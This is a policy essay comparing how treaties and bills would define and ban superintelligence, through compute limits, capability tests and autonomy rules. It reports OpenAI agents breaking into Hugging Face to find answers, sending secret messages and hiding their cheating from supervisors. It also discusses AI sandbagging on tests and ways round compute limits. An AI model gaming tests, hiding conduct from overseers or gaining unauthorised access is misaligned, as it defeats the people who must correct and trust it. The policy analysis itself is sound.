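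His treaty was stricter than MIRI's about existing models, because it prohibited possessing or using any system above the threshold. OpenAI has not published how many operations it took to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023, but outside researchers estimate about 2 × 10²⁵. That is twenty times the threshold, so members would have had to withdraw the model. Under the MIRI agreement, companies could keep running it in monitored datacenters.

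Miotti's treaty defined FLOP as 32-bit operations, but developers do most of their training in shorter formats, so the definition, read literally, would have missed most of the computation in a modern training run. The MIRI draft avoids this by counting either the total operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

A more similar proposal is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It has the same limits of 10²⁴, 10²³ and 10²², and the same threshold of sixteen H100s, which a footnote describes as twice the limit the book calls clearly safe. According to the notes, many of the numbers are guesses and would need more study.

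The two texts differ more in who decides. In the book's version, a council of fifteen countries, including the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council, can approve a new limit by majority vote. If the agency in that version does not respond to a proposed training run within 30 days, the developer may go ahead, though the agency can extend the deadline as often as it likes. The MIRI agreement requires written approval, so a developer that received no reply could not start the run.

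The book's draft also restricts more research than the MIRI text. It covers any improvement to the methods behind frontier models that would increase their abilities or efficiency, and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. The MIRI text restricts such work only if it would bring superintelligence materially closer or make the agreement harder to verify. The wider rule would stop more harmless research, but officials would have fewer judgments to make.

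American bills are harder to compare. Sanders and Casar's bill would require companies to submit plans to the new department before developing advanced AI and to get its approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). An unconfirmed figure of 10²⁵ operations has circulated as the starting point for the bill's temporary pause, but Roll Call mentions no compute limit. If the figure is right, the pause would begin at ten times MIRI's limit and would still cover a new model on the scale of GPT-4. The Los Angeles Times reports that the bill defines superintelligence by what a system can do, so the permanent ban does not depend on compute. The bill remains in committee, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

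A 2025 Senate bill, S. 2938, defines an "advanced" AI system as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Congress Docket. That is a hundred times the MIRI limit. The bill counts integer operations as well as floating-point ones, and it allows the Secretary of Energy to propose a different definition, which Congress would have to approve.

### How a fixed limit loosens

Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year. After n years, a fixed limit on operations therefore allows training that would have needed 3ⁿ times as many operations at the start. That factor reaches ten after about 2.1 years (log 10 ÷ log 3), or about 1.3 years if algorithms improved sixfold each year. A treaty that took two years to negotiate could lose most of its intended margin before anyone signed it.

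Miotti's limit and MIRI's are both 10²⁴ operations, but MIRI's came about two years later. If algorithms improve threefold each year, the later limit permits roughly nine times as much effective training. If they have improved at that rate since GPT-4 came out, a developer could have matched it with 10²⁴ operations by about the end of 2025. When MIRI published its draft, the limit would therefore have allowed new models about as good as GPT-4. This comparison is rough because the threefold figure is an average and some abilities may improve much faster than others.

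As algorithms improve, the size of cluster that members must declare would also have to shrink by two-thirds each year to keep the same assurance. A threshold of 16 H100s would fall to about five after one year, fewer than two after two years, and one after about two and a half. Eventually ordinary home computers would be powerful enough to be dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor them, and think it would be wrong to try.

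The research restrictions are meant to slow the improvement of algorithms, and supervised training runs would show the technical body how much algorithms were improving anyway, so that it could lower the limits. Each lower limit would last only if Washington and Beijing both agreed to it. If either refused, the old limit would return after thirty days, and better algorithms would mean that it allowed more capable AI than when the two countries first accepted it. The majority vote in the book's draft seems better here, although the United States and China may be less willing to join a treaty in which other countries can outvote them.

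### Getting more from the same count

Developers can also make a model more capable without increasing its official count of training operations. One way is distillation, in which they train a small model on a larger one's answers. The small model can learn much of the larger one's skill with far fewer operations than it would need to learn the same things from ordinary text.

The MIRI draft defines a training run as a process that adjusts a model's parameters. A larger "teacher" model's parameters don't change while it writes answers for a smaller "student" model to train on, so the computing power used to write them does not appear to count. A developer could use one of the existing models above 10²⁴ as the teacher and keep the student well below the limit. In a supervised run, inspectors would see the training data, and the technical body could leave this technique, called distillation,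 off its approved list, but nobody would check runs below 10²².

Distillation probably threatens the ban on superintelligence less than it threatens the assumption that a small training run produces a weak model. A student model usually doesn't become much more capable than its teacher, so distillation mostly spreads abilities that already exist. That still matters if those abilities are dangerous.

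Reasoning models raise a different problem. They work through many written steps before answering, and they often do better when they spend more operations on those steps. The draft counts the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason this way, in which the model practises and developers reinforce what succeeds. After that training, the owner can get better results just by running the model for longer, and none of that work counts as training. Miotti's 2023 text had already listed new prompting techniques, which also don't change the model's parameters, among the reasons dangerous AI would need less compute over time.

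Scher and colleagues accept that reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o-series, may be an early sign that their approach is becoming less reliable, but they think the agreement would probably be sufficient if governments adopted it soon. Their main reply is that governments must stop training before any model can cause a catastrophe just by running. If governments wait longer, they will also have to control inference, which would be more invasive.

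As of August 2025, the drafters judged that existing models did not obviously seem able to do much to advance superintelligence through inference. That judgment is more than a year old, and a limit on new training would not have stopped the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face. A treaty that left such models in service would depend heavily on monitoring how people used them, and the drafters warn that such monitoring could become impossible as models improve.

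Developers could also divide a training run among many sites. A hundred groups of sixteen H100s, running at 40% of capacity, could do 10²⁴ operations in about eighteen days if they lost no time communicating. The chips would cost about $50 million at 2025 prices. In practice, slow connections between the sites would leave the chips idle for much of the run, which is one reason developers prefer to put their chips in one building.

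This would be illegal under the MIRI draft, because chips that share a workload form one cluster wherever they are, and members may not break up clusters to avoid declaring them. It would also be hard to detect. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether inspectors could find 1,000 chips at one site, and this setup would spread 1,600 across a hundred places. Scher and colleagues rely on monitoring chip sales, protecting whistleblowers and restricting research into distributed training. The research restriction is especially important because better methods would reduce the need for fast connections, so slow cables would no longer prevent training at the declared datacenters either.

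### Why the drafters restrict research

Scher and colleagues call restricting research controversial and normally a bad idea, but they include it because limits on compute don't stop progress from more efficient methods. Gradual improvement would give governments some warning that the agreement was weakening, but a sudden advance might not. One estimate they cite is that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress at once. They also note that people learn from far less data than AI models do, which suggests that much more efficient methods are possible. Some other approach to AI might need so little compute that no limit on chips would affect it.

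Governments have restricted ideas before. The American Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen worked it out independently. Courts have not settled whether this violates the constitutional right to free speech, because the government dropped its 1979 case against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to publish how the hydrogen bomb works. The United States also used arms-export rules to restrict private work on cryptography until 1996. This precedent is less encouraging, because strong cryptography spread around the world anyway.

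To enforce the restrictions, inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced work. Governments could plausibly monitor that many people. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have some technical knowledge of the field. Scher and colleagues concede that a project on a different kind of AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers.

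The research rules also bring back the arguments about wording that a numerical limit was supposed to avoid. An inspector can check whether a training run will exceed 10²⁴ operations, but judging whether an idea would "significantly" increase a model's abilities or "dramatically" reduce the compute it needs is much harder, especially before anyone has tried it. The draft leaves these decisions to a Research Controls division with a representative from every member country. Its officials would have to predict what a new method could do, even though the drafters chose to count operations because they thought nobody could reliably make such predictions.

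## Defining it by what the system can do

Officials enforcing the research rules in MIRI's treaty would have to guess what a new method might make possible. Some American and British lawmakers would instead judge the AI itself by its abilities. One test is whether it does better than people at many kinds of mental work. The other is whether it could overpower the institutions people would use to stop it, such as armies and police forces.

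Neither description mentions control, although loss of control is the reason the lawmakers give for acting. Sanders wants to ban "systems that humanity cannot fully control", according to his office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reports that Sobel told Parliament that no company, government or individual knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control. Yet both bills would ban even a controllable system if it had the listed abilities. They use high ability as another proxy for lack of control, based on a prediction that people can't control an AI that capable. Amodei would reject that prediction because he believes developers can build such systems safely.

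### Smarter than people

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the word to a wide audience, tentatively defined it as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The open letter of October 2025 similarly describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Both definitions require a system to be much better than people at almost everything. They work well enough in a book or a public appeal, but in court a company could argue for years about whether its system was greatly or only somewhat better than people.

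The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), a bill in the U.S. Congress by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, offers something closer to a legal test. An AI counts as superintelligence if it has, or "can easily be modified" to have, all of three characteristics. It can work autonomously for long stretches towards broad goals, it can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks", and it might be able to change its own functions in ways that could plausibly get around human oversight. Matching people is a much lower bar than greatly exceeding them, but the other two conditions exclude a system that is as clever as a person and only answers questions.

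Less depends on the definition in S. 2938, because the bill doesn't ban superintelligence and nobody would go to prison if an official misjudged what "most domains" means. The bill would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy, partly to help Congress judge whether AI systems might become superintelligent. The programme would also draw up options for preventing or managing that, possibly including nationalisation.

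Sanders and Casar's bill uses a similar definition and makes violations punishable by prison. According to the summary they published on 3 September 2026, the ban covers any AI that can "match or exceed" people's mental abilities across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that "can easily be modified" to do so. The drafters probably borrowed these phrases from S. 2938, since the wording is so close. But matching people was one of three conditions in S. 2938, and in the summary it is enough by itself.

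Twenty days later, the sponsors introduced the bill with a different description. Their 23 September announcement, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted, refers to AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". Both the summary and the announcement add a separate clause about AI that could disempower humanity.

| Text | Compared with humans | Across how much | Easily modified systems |
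|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2014 | "greatly exceeds" | "virtually all domains of interest" | not mentioned |
| Open letter, October 2025 | "significantly outperform all humans" | "essentially all cognitive tasks" | not mentioned |
| S. 2938, September 2025 | "match or exceed" | "most domains or tasks" | included |
| Sanders and Casar, 3 September 2026 | "match or exceed" | "a broad range of domains or tasks" | included |
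| Sanders and Casar, 23 September 2026 | "exceeds" | "most domains" | not mentioned |

A definition that uses "match" covers AGI, so under the 3 September wording the United States would have permanently banned AGI as well as superintelligence. "Exceeds" excludes an AI that only equals people. That difference may not last long in practice, since a developer with an AI as good as a skilled engineer could run thousands of copies day and night. Whether the copies together exceed human performance would depend on whether a court treated them as one system.

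The American texts also don't specify which humans AI is compared with. Under the October letter's "all humans", an AI has to beat the best specialist in every field, but "human cognitive performance" could refer to that specialist, a competent professional or an average adult. If it refers to an average adult, today's chatbots already exceed human performance in many domains, since an average adult can't read Finnish or write a working computer program.

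A "broad range" of domains could be well under half of them, so "most" is stricter, but it requires someone to count the domains. Suppose a regulator lists ten domains and an AI beats people in five of them, including mathematics, which isn't most. If the regulator then splits mathematics into algebra, geometry and statistics, and the AI beats people in all three, it wins in seven of twelve domains and the same system is illegal.

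The phrase "can easily be modified" stops a developer from keeping a system legal by switching off one of its abilities. For example, a company might release a model that refuses to write computer code, even though a customer could remove the refusal with a few hours of further training. The phrase also covers systems that are harmless unless modified, and "easily" could refer to cost, time or skill. The phrase does not appear in the announcement of 23 September, or in the accounts of the bill in the Los Angeles Times and Stan (2026), *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI*. Without the phrase, it would be harder to prosecute a developer who had deliberately limited a system's abilities.

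The sponsors may not have changed their minds during those three weeks. On 3 September the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders also issued a press release, which said the ban covered systems that "surpass human intelligence". So the two documents differed from the first day on whether matching people was enough for a system to be banned, and the later wording may only have corrected a loose summary.

Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, reproduced a post that singled out the words "match or exceed" in the broader version and complained that the proposal went too far. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises the AI industry, objected to a permanent ban by one country. He would accept a temporary pause, perhaps one lasting years, and has asked the Senate for an AI agency. The narrower wording reduces what the ban would cover, but the ban would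 still be permanent and bind only one country.

According to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 midterms, so the next Congress may examine the bill (S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House) more closely than this one has. President Trump would presumably veto it.

### Trump's use of the word

On 22 September 2026, the day before Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that American government documents would now replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". He thought "artificial" made the technology sound fake. "We will only encourage superintelligence," he said. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, he seemed unaware that superintelligence already had a specific meaning.

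The administration's new use of "superintelligence" for AI in general has little effect on the bills, since each defines "artificial superintelligence" for itself and a court would use that definition. It could do more damage in diplomacy. Sanders and Casar want the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence, which in the administration's vocabulary sounds like a proposal to ban all AI, including weather forecasting systems. Roll Call quotes Trump as saying that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". A foreign official could not tell from that whether he meant a lead in ordinary AI or the one system that the bill would forbid. Negotiators would have to define the term each time, and their definitions would again depend on the words "most" and "exceeds".

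### Strong enough to overpower a government

Under ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the draft behind Sobel's bill, an AI system is a superintelligence if it "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" through its capabilities to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" certain human authorities, namely the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. The definition does not refer to human minds. Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, helped draft the bill, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The bill that Sobel introduced, as quoted by Pinsent Masons, uses the same definition but changes "capabilities" to "capability".

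A system doesn't need broad abilities to meet this definition. An AI that could shut down the army's communications and do nothing else might count. Conventional malicious software would not, because it follows fixed instructions, and the draft defines an AI system as one that adapts its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify. An AI could outdo every living scientist and remain legal if it had no way of resisting the authorities, though ControlAI presumably expects that such a capable AI would find one.

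A program that helps fraudsters avoid detection already circumvents the police, so the draft would cover it if circumvention were enough. The draft also requires "serious damage" to national security, which probably excludes such a program, though ControlAI doesn't define "serious".

The threshold also depends on the country's defences. If British engineers secured the government's networks so well that a model could no longer disrupt them, that model might stop counting as a superintelligence in law, even if nobody had changed it. The defensive technology that Buterin favours would therefore narrow the ban.

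In Parliament, Sobel described superintelligent AI as an entity "capable of improving itself, replicating itself and resisting attempts to shut it down", and under no one's command. The definition includes none of these traits, so a powerful enough system would meet it even if it took orders from a hostile government or the British army.

In the summary of 3 September, the American bill's clause about power covers AI able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", with "overthrowing or undermining" the American government as an example. The announcement of 23 September adds the ability to destroy humanity and drops "undermining". Dropping that word was sensible because many things can undermine a government, such as a flood of convincing false news, but very few can overthrow one.

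The Los Angeles Times account of the introduced bill still uses the phrase "plan and execute". Under that wording, the AI must be able both to plan the catastrophe and to carry it out, so a model that only helped terrorists design a virus would fall outside this clause. The bill deals with weapons separately.

The phrase "including by overthrowing the federal government" is less clear. If overthrowing one government counts as disempowering humanity, the American threshold is about as low as the British one. If it is only a possible first step, the AI would also have to be able to defeat everyone else, and this clause would allow a system that could overthrow the US government but not China's.

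### What the British draft restricts along the way

Because nobody can safely test whether an AI could defeat an army, ControlAI's draft relies on smaller signs that inspectors can test for, such as whether the AI can break into a computer. The draft calls these signs precursors and sorts them into resources, skills and accelerants.

Precursor resources are measurable inputs that are essential to building superintelligence. The draft would require the Home Secretary to list computing power as one. Large suppliers would then have to record who uses their chips and for what, though the draft contains no numerical limit. Precursor accelerants are research goals that would make superintelligence much more likely. The only one ControlAI names is automated AI research, which the draft bans outright.

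The skills are closest to the definition itself, because each is something a system would plausibly need to get the better of a government. The Home Secretary must list four: attacking computer systems, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing high-risk technology such as biological weapons. Parliament could approve more. An AI has one of these skills only if it can use it without meaningful human direction.

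ControlAI defines some of the skills more carefully than others. Manipulation counts only if it leads people to do things that a reasonable person would expect to cause serious harm or endanger the public, and the draft exempts conduct that the European Convention on Human Rights protects as free expression. The definition of the financial skill is much looser, covering the ability to obtain enough money to acquire "infrastructure, services, personnel or other resources". Read literally, it includes an AI that could earn enough from odd jobs online to rent a server.

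A developer does not commit an offence just because an AI has one of the four skills. But deliberately trying to make an AI materially better at any of them is the same offence as trying to build superintelligence, even if the developer has good intentions. A company that trained a model to find weaknesses in hospital networks before criminals did could therefore be breaking the law.

A developer who improves a skill by accident would be harder to convict. A court would presume from the improvement that the work carried a substantial risk of leading to superintelligence. Prosecutors would still have to show that the developer ignored that risk, or went ahead despite it, when a reasonable person with the same knowledge and resources would not have. The Home Secretary would prescribe precautions, such as filtering dangerous material out of the training data and making sure training doesn't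 reward the four skills. If a developer skipped a precaution relevant to the risk, a court could normally treat that as proof of recklessness.

An improvement is "material" if an expert in evaluating AI would consider it a meaningful increase in what the system can do. This definition measures change, so people don't have to agree on the level at which a system's hacking ability becomes dangerous.

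Defining superintelligence by what a system can do creates another problem, because skills don't improve separately. A model that gets better at programming usually gets better at breaking into computer systems, and one that learns to explain things patiently may also learn to persuade people of falsehoods. ControlAI anticipates this by requiring precautions to cover abilities likely to produce "transferable gains" in the four skills. Read strictly, that requirement could stop most improvement in general-purpose AI, which is much more than Miotti suggests when he promises that other AI development would continue.

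The draft does require the burden on a developer to be proportionate to the risk. The Home Secretary must also explain to Parliament why the precautions restrict no more than they need to, and review that explanation at least every six months. Such narrow precautions could work for some skills. For example, a developer can remove texts about nerve agents from the training data without making the model much worse at anything else. It is harder to see how anyone could teach a model to program well without teaching it most of what someone needs to know to break into computer systems.

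### Testing for abilities

An AI's abilities are uneven. A system may solve problems that defeat professional mathematicians and still make mistakes that a child would not. If a definition requires superiority in virtually all domains, a dangerous AI could stay legal because it is bad at a few harmless things, such as judging whether furniture will fit through a door. Requiring superiority in only "most domains" allows for a few such weaknesses, but would still leave legal an AI that was superhuman at hacking, persuasion and weapons design and mediocre elsewhere. The clauses about power handle uneven abilities better because they depend on whether the AI's strengths are enough to do the damage the ban is meant to prevent, whatever its harmless weaknesses.

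A test of ability also needs a finished system, and by then it may be too late. This is a weakness of S. 2938, which would forbid developers to deploy a large model unless they took part in the testing programme. "Deploy" here means giving access to people outside the company, so a developer could build the model and use it internally indefinitely, although the programme could demand its code and other materials.

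ControlAI's main proposed offence covers activities designed to develop superintelligence, so prosecutors could bring a case before any superintelligence exists. Weaker models would be tested for precursor skills, and improvement in those skills would serve as the warning. The Home Secretary could also order a developer to stop if a skill was approaching a level that threatened national security, even if the developer had broken no law. Such an order could last six months, and the Home Secretary could renew it.

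That works if abilities grow gradually from one model to the next. A single training run might instead produce a large jump, and the last test before it would have shown nothing alarming. The prescribed precautions would still apply during the run, but they are meant to limit particular skills and might not limit one that developers didn't expect.

The last difficulty is that an AI might do badly on a test on purpose, if it could recognise the test and had a reason to avoid restrictions. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, S. 2938, covers this in its definition of "scheming behavior", which includes an AI's hiding its true capabilities from the people in charge of it. The bill's testing programme would have testers as skilled as sophisticated attackers try to get past a model's restrictions, and would arrange blind evaluations where feasible.

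ControlAI is more concerned about cheating by the developer. Under the draft, inspectors could run their own tests without anyone from the company watching, and the company could not keep a copy of the tests or the detailed results. This would stop a developer from training its next model to pass. It would also make it hard for a developer to challenge a result it thought was wrong, even though a bad result might lead to an order to stop work.

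Keeping tests secret doesn't help if a model can detect that it is being tested. Researchers sometimes check for hidden ability by briefly training a model on the relevant skill, because a model that is deliberately underperforming may improve unusually fast. The draft lets inspectors "operate, test and interact with" a system, but doesn't mention training it. An inspector who trained a system might even commit the offence of improving a precursor skill, because that part of the draft also applies to the government.

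The opposite error is also possible. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) says that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they were looking for answers that would help them complete an assignment. If they had succeeded unnoticed, their score would have overstated their ability at the assigned task. It also would not have shown that they could break into another company, which is more important.

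### Whether the bills reach AI that already exists

The July agents are a useful test of the wordings because the facts are fairly well known. More than a thousand agents got onto the internet on their own and exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. Axios reports that they also tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were going against what their supervisors had asked.

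Judging by the public facts of the attack, both core definitions would have left the agents legal. Those facts don't show that the agents outperformed people across most domains. Skilled human hackers also break into companies, and a successful break-in is little evidence of ability at law or medicine. The facts also don't show that the agents could have overthrown a government or seriously damaged British security.

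The precursors would have covered these agents, which gained unauthorised access without human direction. ControlAI defines the skill of attacking computer systems in almost exactly those terms. In Britain, the model's developer would then have been subject to the rules on improving such skills, although the skill would not have made the existing model illegal.

The American bill is much stricter about precursors. Del Schlangen reported in the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026 that it bans any system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, including the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call mentions three others: deceiving humans, modifying the system's own functions, and helping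 to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of these traits, even inside the company that built it.

Schlangen argues that the bill would therefore outlaw the AI that leading companies are developing today. He cites the sponsors' announcement of 23 September, in which they state that AI models can get around restrictions to hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both capabilities are on the list. He also cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, that Anthropic's models had recently been improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because of AI used in research. He accepts that people could dispute whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but points out that "automate" has no such qualifier.

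He is probably right about the reach of the list, though his case is weakest on AI research. Automating "the process" of AI research could mean automating all of it, and today's systems may do only parts. A press release is also poor evidence of what a statute means. It is easier to show that today's systems can hack and deceive. Programs that bluff at poker have been deceiving humans for years. Unless the bill defines deception narrowly, its sponsors would need to explain why such a program is a step towards superintelligence.

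His argument doesn't show that the definition of superintelligence covers existing AI. Someone who accepts everything he writes about the six traits could shorten the list and leave the ban on superintelligence as it is. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, seems to want a change like this. He told Roll Call that the sponsors deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously but that a more measured approach was necessary.

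Casar's statements suggest that he means the bill to cover existing AI. In the announcement, he promises that it would "immediately halt other dangerous AI capabilities", such as developing biochemical weapons or new AI. The new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which would make little sense if no system had any. According to Tom's Guide, the department could order a dangerous system taken offline, modified or made inoperative. A company might therefore be able to keep a model after removing the dangerous capability, if the ban on possession allowed time for that.

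Casar has also said that the bill would not pause all AI and that he looks forward to medical breakthroughs. The separate pause does have a compute limit, which Stan gives as 10²⁵ operations, citing the bill's section-by-section summary. But the list of traits threatens medical AI more than the compute limit does. A model that can work out how viruses infect cells well enough to design a vaccine could probably also help someone make a virus worse. If "uplift" means any help at all, the bill would ban that model. If it means a great deal of help, officials would have to judge how much help each model gives, using the same imperfect tests.

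## Defining it by autonomy

A model that can design a vaccine is less worrying if it only answers a scientist's questions than if it also orders the materials, hires a laboratory and starts the experiments without asking anyone. Some researchers therefore think a ban should depend on autonomy, an AI's ability to pursue goals over many steps without human direction or approval. Such a ban would allow an AI that is far better than any person at chemistry or mathematics, as long as people decided what to do with its answers. The cognitive test in Sanders and Casar's bill has no such exception.

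### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, treats the letters of AGI as three separate properties. Autonomy is independence of action, generality is breadth of scope, and intelligence is competence at cognitive tasks. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is intelligent but narrow, and a self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. GPT-4 is general, but Aguirre doesn't count it as autonomous, or as intelligent by his standard of matching human experts. He argues that only people currently have all three properties to a high degree, so a system that also had them could replace a person entirely.

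Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, asks readers to imagine a company whose employees all work a hundred times faster than the boss. The boss would soon be approving decisions without time to understand them. If the staff waited for an answer at every step, the boss could keep up, but the company would lose much of its speed. Most existing AI works this way. Aguirre told the podcast network TWiT that tools "sit there until you ask them to do something".

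According to the website for *Keep the Future Human*, systems strong in all three properties "must not be built until we can guarantee they are secure". The essay's appendix turns this rule into a set of licences. A developer whose system is strong in two of the properties only has to register before training it, but needs an approved safety case (a documented argument that the risk is low enough) before deploying it. If the system is strong in all three, a national authority must approve the safety and security plan before training starts. Before deployment, the developer must guarantee a limit on the risk and include a kill switch that nobody can remove.

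Aguirre prohibits a system outright only if it also exceeds a cap of 10²⁷ operations in training or 10²⁰ operations a second when running. The prohibition lasts until countries agree to lift it. So he licenses AGI by its properties but relies on counting operations to stop superintelligence. His training cap is a thousand times MIRI's limit. The cap on running speed is a useful addition because it restricts models that improve by using more computation after training.

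He also suggests stricter rules for an AI with expert knowledge of viruses, even if it is narrow and passive, because a person could misuse its answers.

### A scientist without goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a very capable system that would not act for itself, as an alternative to agents. The paper divides agency slightly differently from Aguirre, into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the actions open to a system), and argues that an AI needs all three to escape human control. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence but have no goals, and it could take only one kind of action, estimating how likely an answer is to be true.

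Scientist AI would have two parts. The first, a world model, proposes theories about what causes what and gives each a weight:

P(theory | data) ∝ P(data | theory) × 2^(−length of the theory in bits)

Theories get more weight the better they fit the data and the shorter they are. If two theories fit equally well and one takes ten more bits to write down, it gets 1/1,024 of the other's weight. The second part, an inference machine, takes a question and a possible answer and averages the theories' predictions by weight. If two theories about a new drug have equal weight, and one gives a 20% chance of liver damage while the other gives none, the machine would give 10%. An ordinary neural network might settle on one theory and report its prediction with too much confidence.

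The design is meant to keep the system from having goals. Each question has one correct probability, given the theories and the data, so the system can't pick among equally good answers to influence events. It learns from a fixed body of data and remembers nothing from one question to the next. Users can also ask for a prediction that assumes nobody will read it, since publishing a forecast, such as one for an election, might change the result.

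Scientist AI is still a research plan. Training would have to succeed perfectly to guarantee the single correct answer, and a real network would only approximate it. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have tried its underlying methods only on short theories in particular fields, with networks much smaller than those of the leading AI companies. They also hope it will eventually help people build superintelligence more safely, so they see it partly as a route to the technology the ban covers.

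MIRI's treaty would forbid even an AI with no goals at all if it outdid people at nearly all cognitive work. Under MAIM, a rival state might also want to sabotage such an AI, since its owners could ask it how to design better weapons.

### Forbidding what a system does

Another approach is to list things that no AI may do, whatever its design. In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Bengio, Hinton and the computer scientist Andrew Yao attended, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, no AI should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance", or take actions to "unduly increase its power and influence". Its other red lines cover deception, cyberattacks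 and weapons of mass destruction.

The rule on copying covers what a system is able to do, whereas the rule on power covers only its actions. An agent with access to its own files and a rented server might break the copying rule without ever trying to copy itself. To comply, its developer would have to block its access to the files as well as train it not to take them. The rule also doesn't specify whose approval is needed, so a careless customer's permission might be enough. The word "unduly" in the rule on power leaves a lot to judgment. An agent that wins customers for a company gains some influence, and presumably the scientists didn't mean to forbid that.

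In September 2025 more than 200 prominent figures, including ten Nobel laureates, signed a letter asking governments to agree on red lines, according to SpaceDaily. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* warned that AI systems were getting "more autonomy to take actions and make decisions in the world". The campaign's examples of possible red lines covered both how people use AI, such as giving it command of nuclear weapons, and what the systems themselves do, such as "self-replication without oversight", in the words of Fast Company (2025). Blog Watch's *AI red lines* describes a "termination principle", under which people must be able to shut a system down "immediately if human control is lost".

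The Beijing list had no separate item on shutdown. The termination principle also covers AIs that don't resist shutdown, because people might fail to stop even a passive program if copies of it were running on computers they couldn't find.

A rule about behaviour is easy to apply after an AI has broken it, but by then it may be too late. A later IDAIS statement, reproduced in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, would therefore require developers to show their national authorities that a system will not cross the Beijing lines. Fast Company reports that the Global Call's organisers also want proof in advance, with independent verification. Requiring proof in advance makes the red lines work more like Aguirre's licences, but it also requires someone to predict what a new model will do, which MIRI's drafters had tried to avoid.

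These lines do not ban superintelligence either. A superhuman agent could comply with all of them if it stayed on its own servers, let people switch it off and did no harm, though its developer would have a great deal to prove.

### Turning a tool into an agent

The main objection to a rule based on autonomy is that turning a capable tool into an agent takes very little work. A programmer writes a loop that queries a model for what someone should do next to reach a goal. The program carries out the answer using tools such as a web browser or a payment account, then sends the model the result and queries it again. The model hasn't changed, but it is now part of a system that pursues a goal. Bengio and colleagues concede that a user could do this to Scientist AI, even by accident.

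Customers also have good reasons to want agents, because software that handles a whole correspondence saves more time than software that drafts a reply and waits for approval. Bengio and colleagues argue that competition between companies and between countries favours more autonomous AI. Aguirre notes that the industry had informally named 2025 the "year of the agent".

Aguirre tries to close the gap with his definitions. A system is strongly autonomous if people can easily make it carry out long tasks in the real world without much supervision. It counts as passive only if it would stay passive "even under modest modification". But he admits it may be hard to build a very general and capable AI that people can't easily make autonomous.

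By Aguirre's own arithmetic, a task with twenty steps succeeds only about half the time if each step is 97% reliable, but about 98% of the time if each step is 99.9% reliable, even when the model runs in the same loop. Programmers had put GPT-4 in loops like this with a program called AutoGPT, yet Aguirre classes it as not strongly autonomous, presumably because it made too many mistakes to qualify. If so, a general model becomes autonomous largely by getting better at each step, and the separate test of autonomy adds little to a test of ability. The superhuman tools that stayed legal would then mostly be narrow ones like AlphaFold.

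Aguirre would also make agents more expensive to sell. Developers of systems high in all three properties would face strict liability, so they would pay for any harm even if they had been careful, as people who handle explosives already must. The liability would be joint, so if one company trained the model and another wrote the loop, a victim could recover the full amount from either responsible company. Developers of passive tools could claim a safe harbour and pay only if they were at fault.

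This partly answers the point about customers, since some would settle for a cheaper tool. But a company can't pay for damage that exceeds everything it owns, and there would be nobody to sue after a catastrophe that killed everyone. Aguirre calls liability the wrong mechanism for preventing large-scale risks and wants licensing used for them instead. After the Hugging Face attack, he asked every country to require licences before development and again before release, to make executives criminally liable for serious harm, and to exclude companies that can't meet basic safety requirements (Aguirre, 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*).

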